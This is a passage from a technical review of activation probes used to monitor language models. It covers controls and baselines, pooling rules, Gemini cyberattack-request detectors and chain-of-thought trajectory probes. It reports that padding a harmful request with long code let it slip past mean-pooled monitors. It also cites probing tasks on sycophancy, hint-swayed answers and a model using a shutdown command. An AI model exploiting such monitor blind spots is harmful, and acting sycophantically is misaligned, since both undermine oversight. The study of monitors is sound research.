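The method came out of a long dispute about motor cortex. When researchers plot the joint activity of its neurons as a moving point, the point tends to rotate. But the analysis is designed to look for rotations, so it might find them almost anywhere. According to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, the first controls rearranged neurons between conditions. Other researchers then found that these controls couldn't distinguish the rotations from trivial ones in a simpler model. Later critics argued that the shuffles merely destroyed the data, and almost any finding looks impressive next to noise. The rotations passed a stricter test that kept the simpler features of the data, though researchers still disagree about what the rotations mean.

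For a language model, one would generate artificial activations with the same means and covariances as the real ones within each class, then train both probes on them. If the richer probe still gains 0.10, means and covariances are enough to produce the gain. A covariance probe should keep its gain, because the artificial activations preserve the covariances it uses.

For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand texts. Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions leaves 1,275 entries, but it might discard the pattern, and having fewer dimensions also weakens the test. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations that were significant in the full set of neurons were no longer significant in a smaller sample, so a null result from a few units is only weak evidence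 that the structure is absent.

### 6. Add baselines from text, length and position

A probe might also beat the average by detecting a property evident from the text. If refused prompts tend to be longer, a probe that estimates length will predict refusals without containing any information about the model's decision. At a minimum, the comparison should include one classifier trained on length alone, one on position in the conversation alone, and one on word counts.

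Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested a word-count baseline, TF-IDF, which counts the words in a chain of thought and gives less weight to words that are common everywhere. They compared it with linear probes, attention probes and probes on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They also had GPT-5.2 read the same text. For seven of the nine tasks, the score was the share of positive cases detected multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.25. On data that differed from the training data, word counts and attention probes scored significantly above chance across these seven tasks. All the trained methods did better on average than GPT-5.2, although seven tasks aren't many.

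In one task, a user mentions that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the method has to detect whether this swayed the model. On the same kind of questions as in training, word counts scored 0.65, the linear probe 0.66 and the attention probe 0.60. On 20 new questions about everyday physics, word counts scored only 0.40, while the attention probe scored 0.67. Only the results on the new questions suggest that the attention probe detected something word counts missed.

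A sycophancy task gave the opposite result. A linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas, but the probes fell to chance on judgements about sarcasm, where the score from word counts dropped least. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. Activation probes did better at predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to shut itself down after repeated criticism. Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes clearly beat every text-based method on this task, but poorly chosen thresholds explain most of their lead over GPT-5.2, which was much smaller in AUROC.

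Matching the data is a stronger control than adding a baseline. For a task about when the model stops reasoning, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each 500-token band, because longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end. They also sampled 50 continuations of each partial chain and kept a chain only if at least 45 agreed. For the shutdown task, they matched cases on the number of turns and the length of the last message.

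The text may contain the information even if a probe beats word counts, because word counts ignore word order and most of the meaning. A language model that reads the text is a more demanding baseline. But GPT-5.2 was given at most a handful of examples, while the probes had hundreds or thousands. A fair test would train a text model on the same labels as the probes.

### 7. Hold out whole sources

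A random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept texts that shared a question in the same set so that the probe couldn't exploit the shared wording. Splitting tokens requires even more care, because a thousand tokens from ten conversations are closer to ten independent examples than to a thousand, and a flexible probe can learn to recognise the conversations.

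Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how much a probe's score can depend on how the data are split between training and testing. They took activations from a model's chain of thought and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes distinguished the two on new questions from the same task with an average AUROC of 0.84. The average fell to 0.71 on a different task of the same reasoning type, and to 0.65 across reasoning types.

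Some of the signal is shared across tasks, since 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks were above chance, but much of it is specific to a task. The relevant measure of a richer probe is its gain over a probe trained on the average, tested on sources that neither probe saw in training. A gain of 0.10 that disappears on new sources may be real but specific to one dataset.

### 8. Change the pattern and see what the model does

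A gain that passes the first seven steps shows that the activations contain a readable pattern, but the model may not use it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' model clearly represented time horizons, which formed ordered clusters from seconds to centuries. Yet when given a deadline of one to five years, it chose a payment due in ten years about half the time, even though only the other option could have met the deadline.

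The best layer for reading a property may also differ from the best layer for changing it. In the same model, probe accuracy peaked at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at 26. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap, where steering was strongest at layer 23 and the probe generalised best at layer 32. One plausible reason is that the model's choice is mostly settled by the later layers, where a probe can still read it but steering has little effect.

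Interventions need controls, because any large enough change to the activations can change the output. The preference study compared its vector with a random vector of the same size, which had no effect on the model's choices. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used control vectors of equal length at right angles to the tested direction. These controls are sensible but fairly weak, since a model may be insensitive to most random directions.

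Mehrafarin and Konstas used a stricter control. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations and, separately, the failed ones from the same chain of thought. They then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along one of these averages. Llama's accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 80% with the recovering average and fell to 9% with the failed one. Both averages came from the same text and layer, so general disruption can't explain the difference. But labeling the activations required the correct answers, so the 80% isn't what the model could achieve unaided.

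The best directions, computed separately for each question, combined the two averages and reached 85% accuracy. Averaging these directions over all the questions in a task removed the whole effect, and accuracy went back to 46%.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. A probe's weights are partly there to cancel noise, so they may not point along the difference between the classes. If one unit carries the signal plus some noise and another carries only the same noise, the best weights are (1, −1). Pushing the model along these weights also changes the second unit, which doesn't carry the signal. Removing a single direction isn't conclusive either, as *Refit the Probe* notes in its subtitle, because the same information may be available in other directions.

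None of these experiments directly tested a pattern that an average misses. One could test for one by adding a vector to the activation at one token and subtracting it at another, which leaves the average at that layer unchanged. The control would be random vectors of the same size at the same two tokens. If only the chosen pattern changes what the model does, the model responds to something the average at that layer misses. A mean-pooled probe at a later layer might still detect the change.

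## How much does the choice of pooling change what a probe finds?

Several designs lie between the plain mean and the plain maximum, and published comparisons differ on which works best. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a mean-pooled probe missed 99% of the attacks that researchers had inserted into very long prompts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested six designs on conversations with high or low stakes, and the mean was among the best three.

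### Designs between the mean and the maximum

Let s_t be a linear probe's score for token t. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score that mixes each new token's score with the previous running score:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}, \qquad \text{EMA}_0 = 0$$

The probe's output is the highest value the running score reaches. With α = 0.5, token scores of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0 give running scores of 0, 0, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, so the output is 2.5. Two 5s in a row would give 3.75, and a longer run of 5s would bring the output closer to 5. Researchers train the weights with ordinary mean pooling and switch to the moving average only when they use the probe.

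The maximum of rolling means works similarly. It averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

Both rules depend on whether high scores are next to each other. The sequences 5, 0, 0, 5 and 0, 5, 5, 0 have the same mean and the same maximum, but the rolling mean over two tokens gives 2.5 for the first and 5 for the second, and the moving average gives 2.8 and 3.75. Neither rule captures much about order on a larger scale. For both 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0, the moving average gives 0.75 and the rolling mean gives 1.

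Softmax pooling gives each token a weight that grows with its own score:

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{s_t/T}\, s_t}{\sum_t e^{s_t/T}}$$

A high temperature T brings the result close to the mean, and a low T brings it close to the maximum. For one 5 and four zeros, the result is 2.0 at T = 5 and 4.9 at T = 1.

An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own weighting vector q and scoring vector v, and it adds up their results:

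$$f = \sum_h \frac{\sum_t e^{q_h \cdot y_t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{q_h \cdot y_t}}$$

In the simplest version, y_t is the activation at token t. The Gemini researchers first passed each activation through a small neural network, so their y_t is that network's output.

MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_h \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

Each head can take its maximum from a different token. If one head reaches 3 at token 40 and another reaches 2 at token 9,000, their total is 5, even if no single token would have produced that much.

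Sliding-window scoring combines attention with rolling means. For each window of w tokens, ten by default in the Gemini work, it computes an attention-weighted average of the values v_j = v · y_j in the window, and the highest average becomes the score:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

The α_j are the attention weights. The softmax divides each weight by a sum over all tokens, so the weights depend on the whole text. In a window's score, that sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score depends only on the tokens inside the window.

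### Short training prompts and very long test prompts

The Gemini researchers used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short material. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

Each long attack combined a harmful request with code from public repositories. The request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Long harmless prompts had the same structure, with an ordinary coding question in place of the harmful request.

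They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also used validation data, all of it short, to set the threshold above which a probe raises an alarm. The table gives error rates on the test data. The moving-average row shows the probe called "Rolling Exp" in the paper's results.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
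|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Sliding-window attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean-pooled probe detected most of the short attacks and almost none of the long ones. Dilution would produce this pattern, since the request makes up a tiny share of a long text. But the threshold probably contributed as well. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code pulls every prompt's score towards the same value, and if that value lies below a threshold chosen on short prompts, the probe will hardly ever flag a prompt. The attacks might still score slightly higher than the harmless prompts. Unlike the error rates, an AUROC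 for the long prompts alone would show how much of the signal survived.

The attention probe also failed because, although it can learn to give irrelevant tokens little weight, it never ignores them completely. Suppose each of 50 tokens in a harmful request has a weight of e⁶, about 403, and every other token has a weight of 1. The request then gets 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

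In the paper's results, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. This contradicts the paper's description, at one point, of the probe's problem on long prompts as "overtriggering", meaning too many false alarms.

Rules based on a maximum have the reverse problem, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. In the earlier model of independent token scores, a maximum probe with a threshold of 4 raises a false alarm on about 3% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and nearly all harmless texts of 900,000 tokens. Real scores are correlated, so the increase should be less extreme, but the moving average and MultiMax both flagged far more long harmless prompts than the mean did.

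How the researchers trained the probe also mattered. When they trained it with attention and switched to MultiMax only for testing, it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Training with MultiMax from the start reduced this to 7.8%, but a version with 20 heads, also trained with MultiMax, flagged 82%.

Sliding windows avoided most of both problems. A window of ten tokens is short enough that the surrounding code can't dilute a request, and one odd token usually can't raise the window's average much. A variant that used the same trained probe design but took MultiMax scores at test time did about equally well, with an overall error of 2.5%. So did a design from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that automatically searches for better programs. All three beat the two linear probes, but random variation between training runs is too large to tell which of the three is best. The sliding-window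 probe had a lower error than both linear probes in every resampling of the training runs.

An attention probe trained on long prompts as well as short ones missed only 1.3% of long attacks, as the last row of the table shows. This complicates any claim that the pooling rule was at fault, because the rule can handle a million tokens if the weights suit that length. Training on short prompts alone didn't produce such weights. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. That expense gives a company that retrains its probes often a good reason to prefer a better pooling rule.

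The overall error depends heavily on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because nearly all real traffic is harmless. This helps explain why the moving average ranks below the mean, even though it missed under 2% of the long attacks and the mean missed almost all of them. Someone who cared more about missed attacks would rank the two differently.

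### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They trained probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and requests involving tools. They report that mean, softmax and attention pooling worked best. Max pooling, last-token pooling and the maximum of rolling means did worse.

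They think the weaker designs probably do worse because they concentrate on a few strong activations and miss the wider context needed to judge the stakes. This suggests using a maximum to detect a local event, such as one harmful request in a large amount of code, and an average to detect a property of the whole exchange.

The two main results fit this rule, though the details fit it less closely. The Gemini researchers designed their long attacks to be local, and stakes usually depend on the whole situation. A question about a drug dose, for example, may be trivial in a quiz but serious in an emergency.

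The length of the text also matters, separately from the kind of property. On short prompts, where the definition of an attack was the same, the mean missed 13.7% of attacks and MultiMax missed 15.3%. But MultiMax raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions about security (4.7% compared with 11.4%), so it was probably the better probe there too. The difference was small compared with the one on long prompts, so most of the maximum's advantage in detecting attacks came from the amount of text around the request.

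The Gemini tests also included conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns, from questions that look harmless or ambiguous. The mean should do well on these if the rule is right, but it missed 63% of the attacks and flagged 8.2% of the harmless conversations on similar topics, while MultiMax missed 31% and flagged 3.3%. MultiMax was better on both counts, so a different threshold doesn't explain its lead. This isn't a clean counterexample to the rule, though, because the conversations escalate until the request is explicitly malicious, and a probe may be able to detect the attack from the last few turns alone.

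The high-stakes training data may also have put max pooling at a disadvantage. To stop the probes from relying on words like "emergency" and "trivial", McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts and removed the examples it classified most easily. This sensible precaution also removed many of the texts in which a single word reveals the label, and max pooling presumably works best on those texts.

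The paper's list of failures includes both kinds of error. A probe rated the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of one word. The probes also made errors on high-stakes content inside an otherwise harmless conversation, and dilution could well be the cause. So even when a property seems to belong to a whole exchange, the evidence for it is sometimes in only a small part of the text.

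A maximum may also be harder to train, which could make it do worse in one study even if the property itself was local. When a probe averages over tokens, every token in a text affects how training adjusts the weights, but with a maximum only the highest-scoring token does, so a poor choice early in training can persist. The Gemini results are consistent with this, since the errors of some MultiMax variants varied widely with their random starting point.

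A proper test of the rule would independently vary the amount of irrelevant text and the number of tokens that carry evidence, keep the label the same, and compare AUROCs. Neither study did this. The rule is a reasonable first guess for choosing a probe, but a few hundred labelled examples from the intended use would be a better guide. Such examples may also matter more than the choice of probe. In the high-stakes study, 32 extra examples from the target data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

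### The effect of the dataset and the optimiser

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared pooling rules on two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling on one group of classification datasets, which included news topics, banking queries and jailbreak attempts. Last-token pooling generally did better on another group, called Neurons In A Haystack.

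How well a probe on the last token works depends on whether the model has gathered the relevant information by the end of the text, which a researcher can't easily tell in advance. The rule about local and global properties doesn't help predict this, because it covers only maximums and averages.

EleutherAI also gave its attention probes a position bias. Each head learns a number p and gives token t a weight proportional to

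$$e^{q \cdot x_t + p\,t}$$

If p is positive, later tokens get more weight, so unlike basic attention pooling, this version can distinguish 0, 0, 1, 1 from 1, 1, 0, 0. With p = 1 and no other differences between the tokens, the first sequence scores 0.88 and the second 0.12. As p grows, the probe approaches a last-token probe.

An attention probe with a position bias can compute the same thing as a last-token probe, so in principle it should do at least as well. But it wasn't clearly better on the Haystack datasets, and its results there were noisy. Training may fail to find a good solution from limited data in 500 steps, even when the probe can represent one.

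The number of heads also mattered. With eight heads, the attention probe beat the mean on most of the first group of datasets, but with one head the results were mixed. On the Haystack datasets, even one head beat the mean. The "attention probes" in two different studies may therefore have quite different abilities.

A probe's performance can depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts its weights during training, and this complicates comparisons between pooling rules. EleutherAI trained mean-pooled probes with two standard optimisers, AdamW and LBFGS, and the LBFGS probes did better. The pooling was the same, so the difference is not evidence of what an average discards. Logistic regression has a single best solution, and two optimisers given enough time should end up close to it. The likeliest explanation is that AdamW stopped before reaching it.

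The choice of optimizer changed how the designs compared. The eight-head attention probe always beat the mean-pooled probe trained with AdamW, but it didn't always beat the one trained with LBFGS, though it usually did. A researcher who trained every probe with AdamW would have overestimated how much attention pooling adds, even though the comparison would have looked fair.

### A collapse that disappeared

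Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues made the strongest claim against averaging in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (May 2026). They studied reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, and tried to predict from the prompt and the chain of thought whether the final answer would be harmful. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labeled the answers as harmful or not. In the first version of the paper, average pooling scored about 50% AUROC, while max pooling mostly exceeded 90%.

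Their probe was more elaborate than a linear one, with 50 to 80 million parameters in total. At every second layer, starting about a quarter of the way up the model, a small network turned each token's activation into a vector of 256 numbers. Max pooling then kept each coordinate's highest value across the tokens, so different coordinates could come from different tokens, much as different heads can in MultiMax. A linear classifier scored the pooled vector at each layer, and a final stage combined the layers.

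The researchers first tested four models (a version of Llama 8B trained to reason and three sizes of Qwen3) with four kinds of training data, for 16 combinations. The revised paper covers seven models, including two from the Gemma family, and its results for averaging are completely different.

| Pooling | First version, average of the 16 combinations | Revised version, seven models |
|---|---|---|
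| Average | 48.1% | 91.3% |
| Maximum | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| Last token | 53.4% | 72.0% |

The maximum's lead over the average shrank from 46 points to 1.2. The models and settings differ between the versions, but adding three models can't raise a mean score from near 50% to above 90%. Even if all three had scored 100%, the mean over all seven would have been about 70%.

To explain the collapse, the first version suggested that averaging dilutes a peak among the many neutral tokens of a long chain of thought, while max pooling retains it like an "envelope detector". The conclusions of the revised paper don't mention the earlier figures or explain the change. They still favour max pooling, but the only reason given is that it separates the classes most cleanly. The acknowledgements thank the reviewers for making the work sounder, but don't name any particular correction.

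Results in the first version suggested that dilution was not the whole explanation. Dilution pushes an AUROC towards 50%, but four of the 16 results for average pooling were between 32% and 37%. These probes ranked harmful cases below harmless ones much more often than chance would, so they must have picked up a real signal but applied it in the wrong direction. That is more typical of a mismatch between training and testing than of a diluted signal.

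An appendix to the first version also seems inconsistent with the main result. It compares single-layer probes with and without pooling. At layer 13, for instance, the probes that used both the prompt and the response reached 95.0% without pooling and 95.2% with it. The appendix doesn't define the unpooled version, but if it read a single token, as the name suggests, it is unclear why last-token probes performed close to chance in the main experiment.

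The shape of the probes' curves offers another clue. Chrabąszcz and colleagues followed the score through the text, token by token, and in the first version they reported that the curves for average pooling oscillated rapidly. A running average shouldn't do that. When token t arrives, the average moves by

$$\bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \bar{x}_{t-1}}{t}$$

so by the 500th token, a new activation can shift it by only 1/500 of the distance between them. The curve ought to become smoother as the text grows. Scores for individual tokens, on the other hand, could easily jump around.

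In the revised conclusions, the unstable curve comes from "an unpooled probe evaluated at a single token". The researchers may have originally trained a probe on averages and then applied it to single tokens. That would explain the oscillation and could also explain the scores below 50%, since a single activation can look very different from the averages a probe was trained on. This is a guess based on the wording of the two versions.

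According to the revised figures, averaging loses very little when a probe predicts harmful answers from a chain of thought. This is consistent with the Gemini result, because a chain of thought that leads to a harmful answer probably discusses the harmful request throughout, so much less irrelevant text dilutes the signal than in a million tokens of code. But dilution also seemed to explain the collapse, which was apparently not real. Since dilution could explain either result, neither is much evidence for it.

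## Does the course of a probe's score over time predict the output better?

A static probe gives one score for a whole text, but a probe can also give a new score after every token. These scores form a probe trajectory, which may rise, fall or swing back and forth before the model answers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted harmful answers and mathematical errors from probe trajectories, often better than with static probes. But their experiments don't establish that the order of the scores explains the improvement.

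### How to build a trajectory

The score at token t may use only the tokens up to t, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues' max-pooled probe takes its maximum over those tokens alone. With φ(x_i) for the 256 numbers that it computes from the activation at token i, the score at one layer is

$$u_t = \max_{i \le t} \varphi(x_i), \qquad s_t = w \cdot u_t + b$$

This is a cumulative maximum, taken separately for each coordinate. The trajectory consists of the layers' combined scores, expressed as probabilities.

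The values in u_t never fall, but the score can, because some weights are negative. Suppose two coordinates have weights 1 and −1, and the first token gives (2, 0) and the second (0, 3). The maximum then goes from (2, 0) to (2, 3), and the score falls from 2 to −1. The score after the final token equals the static probe's score, so the trajectory contains the static score and all the scores before it.

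A probe that reads each token separately produces a much rougher curve, with scores from 0 to 1 that changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. According to an appendix to the revised paper, average pooling had seemed to fail in the first version because rounding in a low-precision number format erased the small differences that decided the predictions, not because of a mismatch between training and testing. The error didn't affect the max-pooled probes used for the trajectories.

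### Which features use the order of the scores?

Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed 55 features of each trajectory and gave them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Shuffling the scores within the prompt and within the chain of thought would change some of these features but not others.

| Unchanged by shuffling the scores | Changed by shuffling the scores |
|---|---|
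| Mean, median and maximum | Slope and curvature |
| Variance and interquartile range | Last score, and its ratio to the maximum |
| Share of tokens above 0.8 or below 0.2 | Rate of crossing the trajectory's own mean |
| Share of tokens above 0.7 | Longest unbroken run above 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Ratio of the chain of thought's mean to the prompt's | Correlation between neighbouring scores (autocorrelation) |

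The scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 have the same mean, variance and maximum. But the first sequence crosses its mean three times and the second once. The correlation between each score and the next is −1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The cumulative maximum complicates this division, because even the mean of its trajectory contains some information about when a strong signal arrived. If a coordinate has the values 5, 0, 0, 0, its cumulative maximum is 5, 5, 5, 5, with a mean of 5. If the 5 comes last, the cumulative maximum is 0, 0, 0, 5, with a mean of 1.25.

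### Gains in predicting harmful answers

The researchers tested all 112 combinations of seven models, four training sets and four test sets. The gain from trajectories depended heavily on how good the static probe was.

| Static probe's AUROC | Combinations | Average gain | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
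| 80 or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

Trajectories improved the result in all 34 of the weakest cases. The average gain over all 112 combinations was about 8 points. Weak probes have more room to improve, so it is unsurprising that the gains are somewhat concentrated there.

Part of the random forest's gain may also come from a second round of training on more relevant labels. The probe learned from texts in a fixed template, with labels from the original datasets, while the forest learned from the models' own chains of thought, with labels for what each model then did.

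An AUROC far below 50 causes another problem, which is easiest to see on Aegis, a safety dataset. The probes in the table below were trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. The last two columns differ in the source of the random forest's training data.

| Model | Static probe | Forest trained on WildGuardMix | Forest trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 |
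| Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

The static probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 30.7, which means it usually ranked harmful cases below harmless ones. Reversing its ranking would give 69.3. A forest trained on Aegis can learn this reversal from the labels, so its score of 93.3 should be compared with 69.3, which makes the gain 24.0 points instead of 62.6.

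The forest trained on WildGuardMix reached 80.2. Reversal can't explain that, because the forest saw no labels from Aegis and the static probe was not reversed on WildGuardMix's test set, where its AUROC was 86.2. The trajectory must have contained useful information that the last score lacked. In the five models whose static probes were not reversed, the same kind of forest gained 4.7 points on average, which is probably a better guide to the gain to expect from trajectories on new data.

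That additional information need not be about order. For example, a forest could improve by using the average score over the prompt, if the prompt contains more information about the coming answer than the end of the chain of thought does.

None of the tests shuffled the order of the scores, so they can't show whether the order mattered. The researchers replaced their 55 features with catch22, a public set of time-series features, and separately with a small neural network that took the curve directly as input. Both gave similar results, so the gain doesn't depend on the particular features.

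The features that mattered most for predicting harm included the last score, which is the static probe's output, and the ratio of the last score to the maximum. The ratio distinguishes a text that peaked at 0.9 and ended at 0.3 from one that never rose above 0.3. It captures only very simple information about the course of the score, since shuffling the scores before the last token would not change it.

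A direct test would train one forest only on the features that ignore order and another on all 55 features of shuffled scores. Because the scores depend on a cumulative maximum over the tokens' vectors, the test should also include a third forest, trained on scores computed after shuffling those vectors. If all three did as well as the original, the order would add nothing to the prediction.

### Errors in mathematics

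Features that depend on order seem to matter more for mathematical errors. The most important of these included how often the score crossed its own mean and the variance of its acceleration (the change from one step's movement to the next). The ten most important features for mathematics did not overlap with the ten for harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that incorrect reasoning produces an erratic curve.

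The forest was trained on six of the seven categories of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on the seventh. It beat the static probe in 38 of 49 comparisons and by 6.3 points on average, but much of that average came from the two Gemma models, where it led by 16.4 and 13.7 points. Its lead averaged 2.8 points across the other five models, and on R1-Llama-8B it did 3.4 points worse than the static probe. In some categories a model gave only six to eight wrong answers, and just eight of the 49 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests.

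The trajectory did not improve error prediction for any of the Qwen or Llama models when the forest was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or the reverse. On GSM8K, its predictions were considerably worse than the static probe's. An earlier draft reported the opposite because its classifiers were trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, and only the best of three was kept for each comparison.

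The Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K. To gain 56.6 points, the static probe must have scored 43.4 or less, so at least one of these probes was also reversed. The paper reports a correlation of −0.93 between the static probe's score and the gain on GSM8K and treats this as a regular pattern, but part of that correlation comes from calculating the gain as the trajectory's score minus the static probe's score. If every trajectory score had been 80, the correlation would have been exactly −1.

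Chain length may also explain some of the mathematical results. The researchers removed the number of tokens from the features, but several remaining features still depend on length, such as the total number of peaks and the crossing rate. A score that crosses its mean once has a crossing rate of 1/400 in a chain of 400 tokens and 1/2,600 in a chain of 2,600.

Their test of early prediction makes this concern more serious. The forest reached an average AUROC of 85.7 from the first 5% of the chain of thought and 84.2 from all of it, which suggests that errors can be detected almost at once. However, 5% of a chain is 21 tokens at the lower quartile of length and 129 at the upper, so the excerpt's length reveals the length of the whole chain. With the first 50 tokens of every chain, the AUROC was only 77.7, even though 50 tokens is more than 5% of most chains. Chrabąszcz and colleagues think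 the signal lies mainly in the longer chains, and they point out that the static probe does worse with a fixed number of tokens. Both points could be true, but a classifier trained on length alone would be a better check. A monitor also couldn't pick out the first 5% while the model is still reasoning, because the final length isn't yet known.

### Following the activations themselves

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, followed the activations directly, without training a probe. They divided a chain of thought into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the activations in each segment. With the averages written as h₁ to h_N, they computed three quantities at each layer:

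$$\text{Net Change} = \frac{\lVert h_N - h_1 \rVert}{N}$$

$$\text{Cumulative Change} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert h_n - h_{n-1} \rVert$$

$$\text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \cos(h_n - h_{n-1},\; h_N - h_1)$$

Net Change is the distance between the first and last segments, divided by the number of segments. Cumulative Change is the total length of the path through the segments. Aligned Change measures how closely the steps follow the direction of the overall movement, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. All three average over the tokens within each segment but still depend on the order of the segments.

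The researchers tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and route-finding problems, generating five answers to each problem. The average AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers was 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change. The best measure based on the model's confidence in its answer reached 0.59. Correct answers tended to follow shorter, more direct paths.

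All three quantities also depend on length. Suppose the activations moved at random, in independent steps of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so the N − 1 steps between N segments would cover a net distance of about √(N − 1).

| Random movement | 10 segments | 40 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Cumulative Change | 9 | 39 |
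| Aligned Change | 0.33 | 0.16 |

A longer random path therefore has lower Net Change, higher Cumulative Change and lower Aligned Change, which is the pattern Vilas and colleagues found for incorrect answers. If harder problems lead to longer chains and more mistakes, length could produce much of this result even if the direction of movement were unrelated to correctness.

The researchers tested length only by choosing the shortest of the five answers to each problem. This was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote, so they conclude that length is an unreliable guide. But that test compares answers to the same problem, while the AUROCs combine answers to different problems, so the right comparison would be an AUROC for length alone. For Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, where the method's gains over the majority vote were largest (9.4 to 14.1 points), choosing the shortest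 answer gained 10 points.

Chain length is less likely to explain the results from partial chains, because all the chains still running at a fixed point have the same length so far. The signals already had AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Problem difficulty could still explain this, since harder problems may produce both unusual activations and more errors.

Vilas and colleagues also used the signals to reduce computation. They generated up to five answers one at a time, stopping when an answer's signal passed a threshold and taking a majority vote if none did. Compared with always generating five answers, this saved 48% of the tokens on average (ranging from 14% to 70%) and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. In another test, they started five chains and stopped all but the most promising one after 2,000 tokens, which saved 61% of the tokens.

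Most of these savings come from generating fewer answers, which doesn't require a good signal. Accepting the first answer every time would save about 80%. The savings are valuable only if choosing answers by the signal works better than choosing at random, and the paper doesn't compare the two. The competition set also has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points.

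### Correct and incorrect solutions diverge late

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, controlled for length more carefully. They told Llama 3.1 8B to write its solutions to GSM8K problems as numbered steps, with a marker before the final answer. They recorded the activation just before each step and just before the answer marker.

From the first step to the second, activations moved almost equally far in correct solutions (170.1) and incorrect ones (169.8). Between the last step and the answer marker, they moved farther in correct solutions (115.0) than in incorrect ones (101.6). A classifier that used the change from the first step to the second predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers. A classifier that used both the activation before the answer marker and the change since the last step averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best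 layer.

Length explains little of this. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65. On data balanced by length, the trajectory features scored 0.847, compared with 0.852 without balancing.

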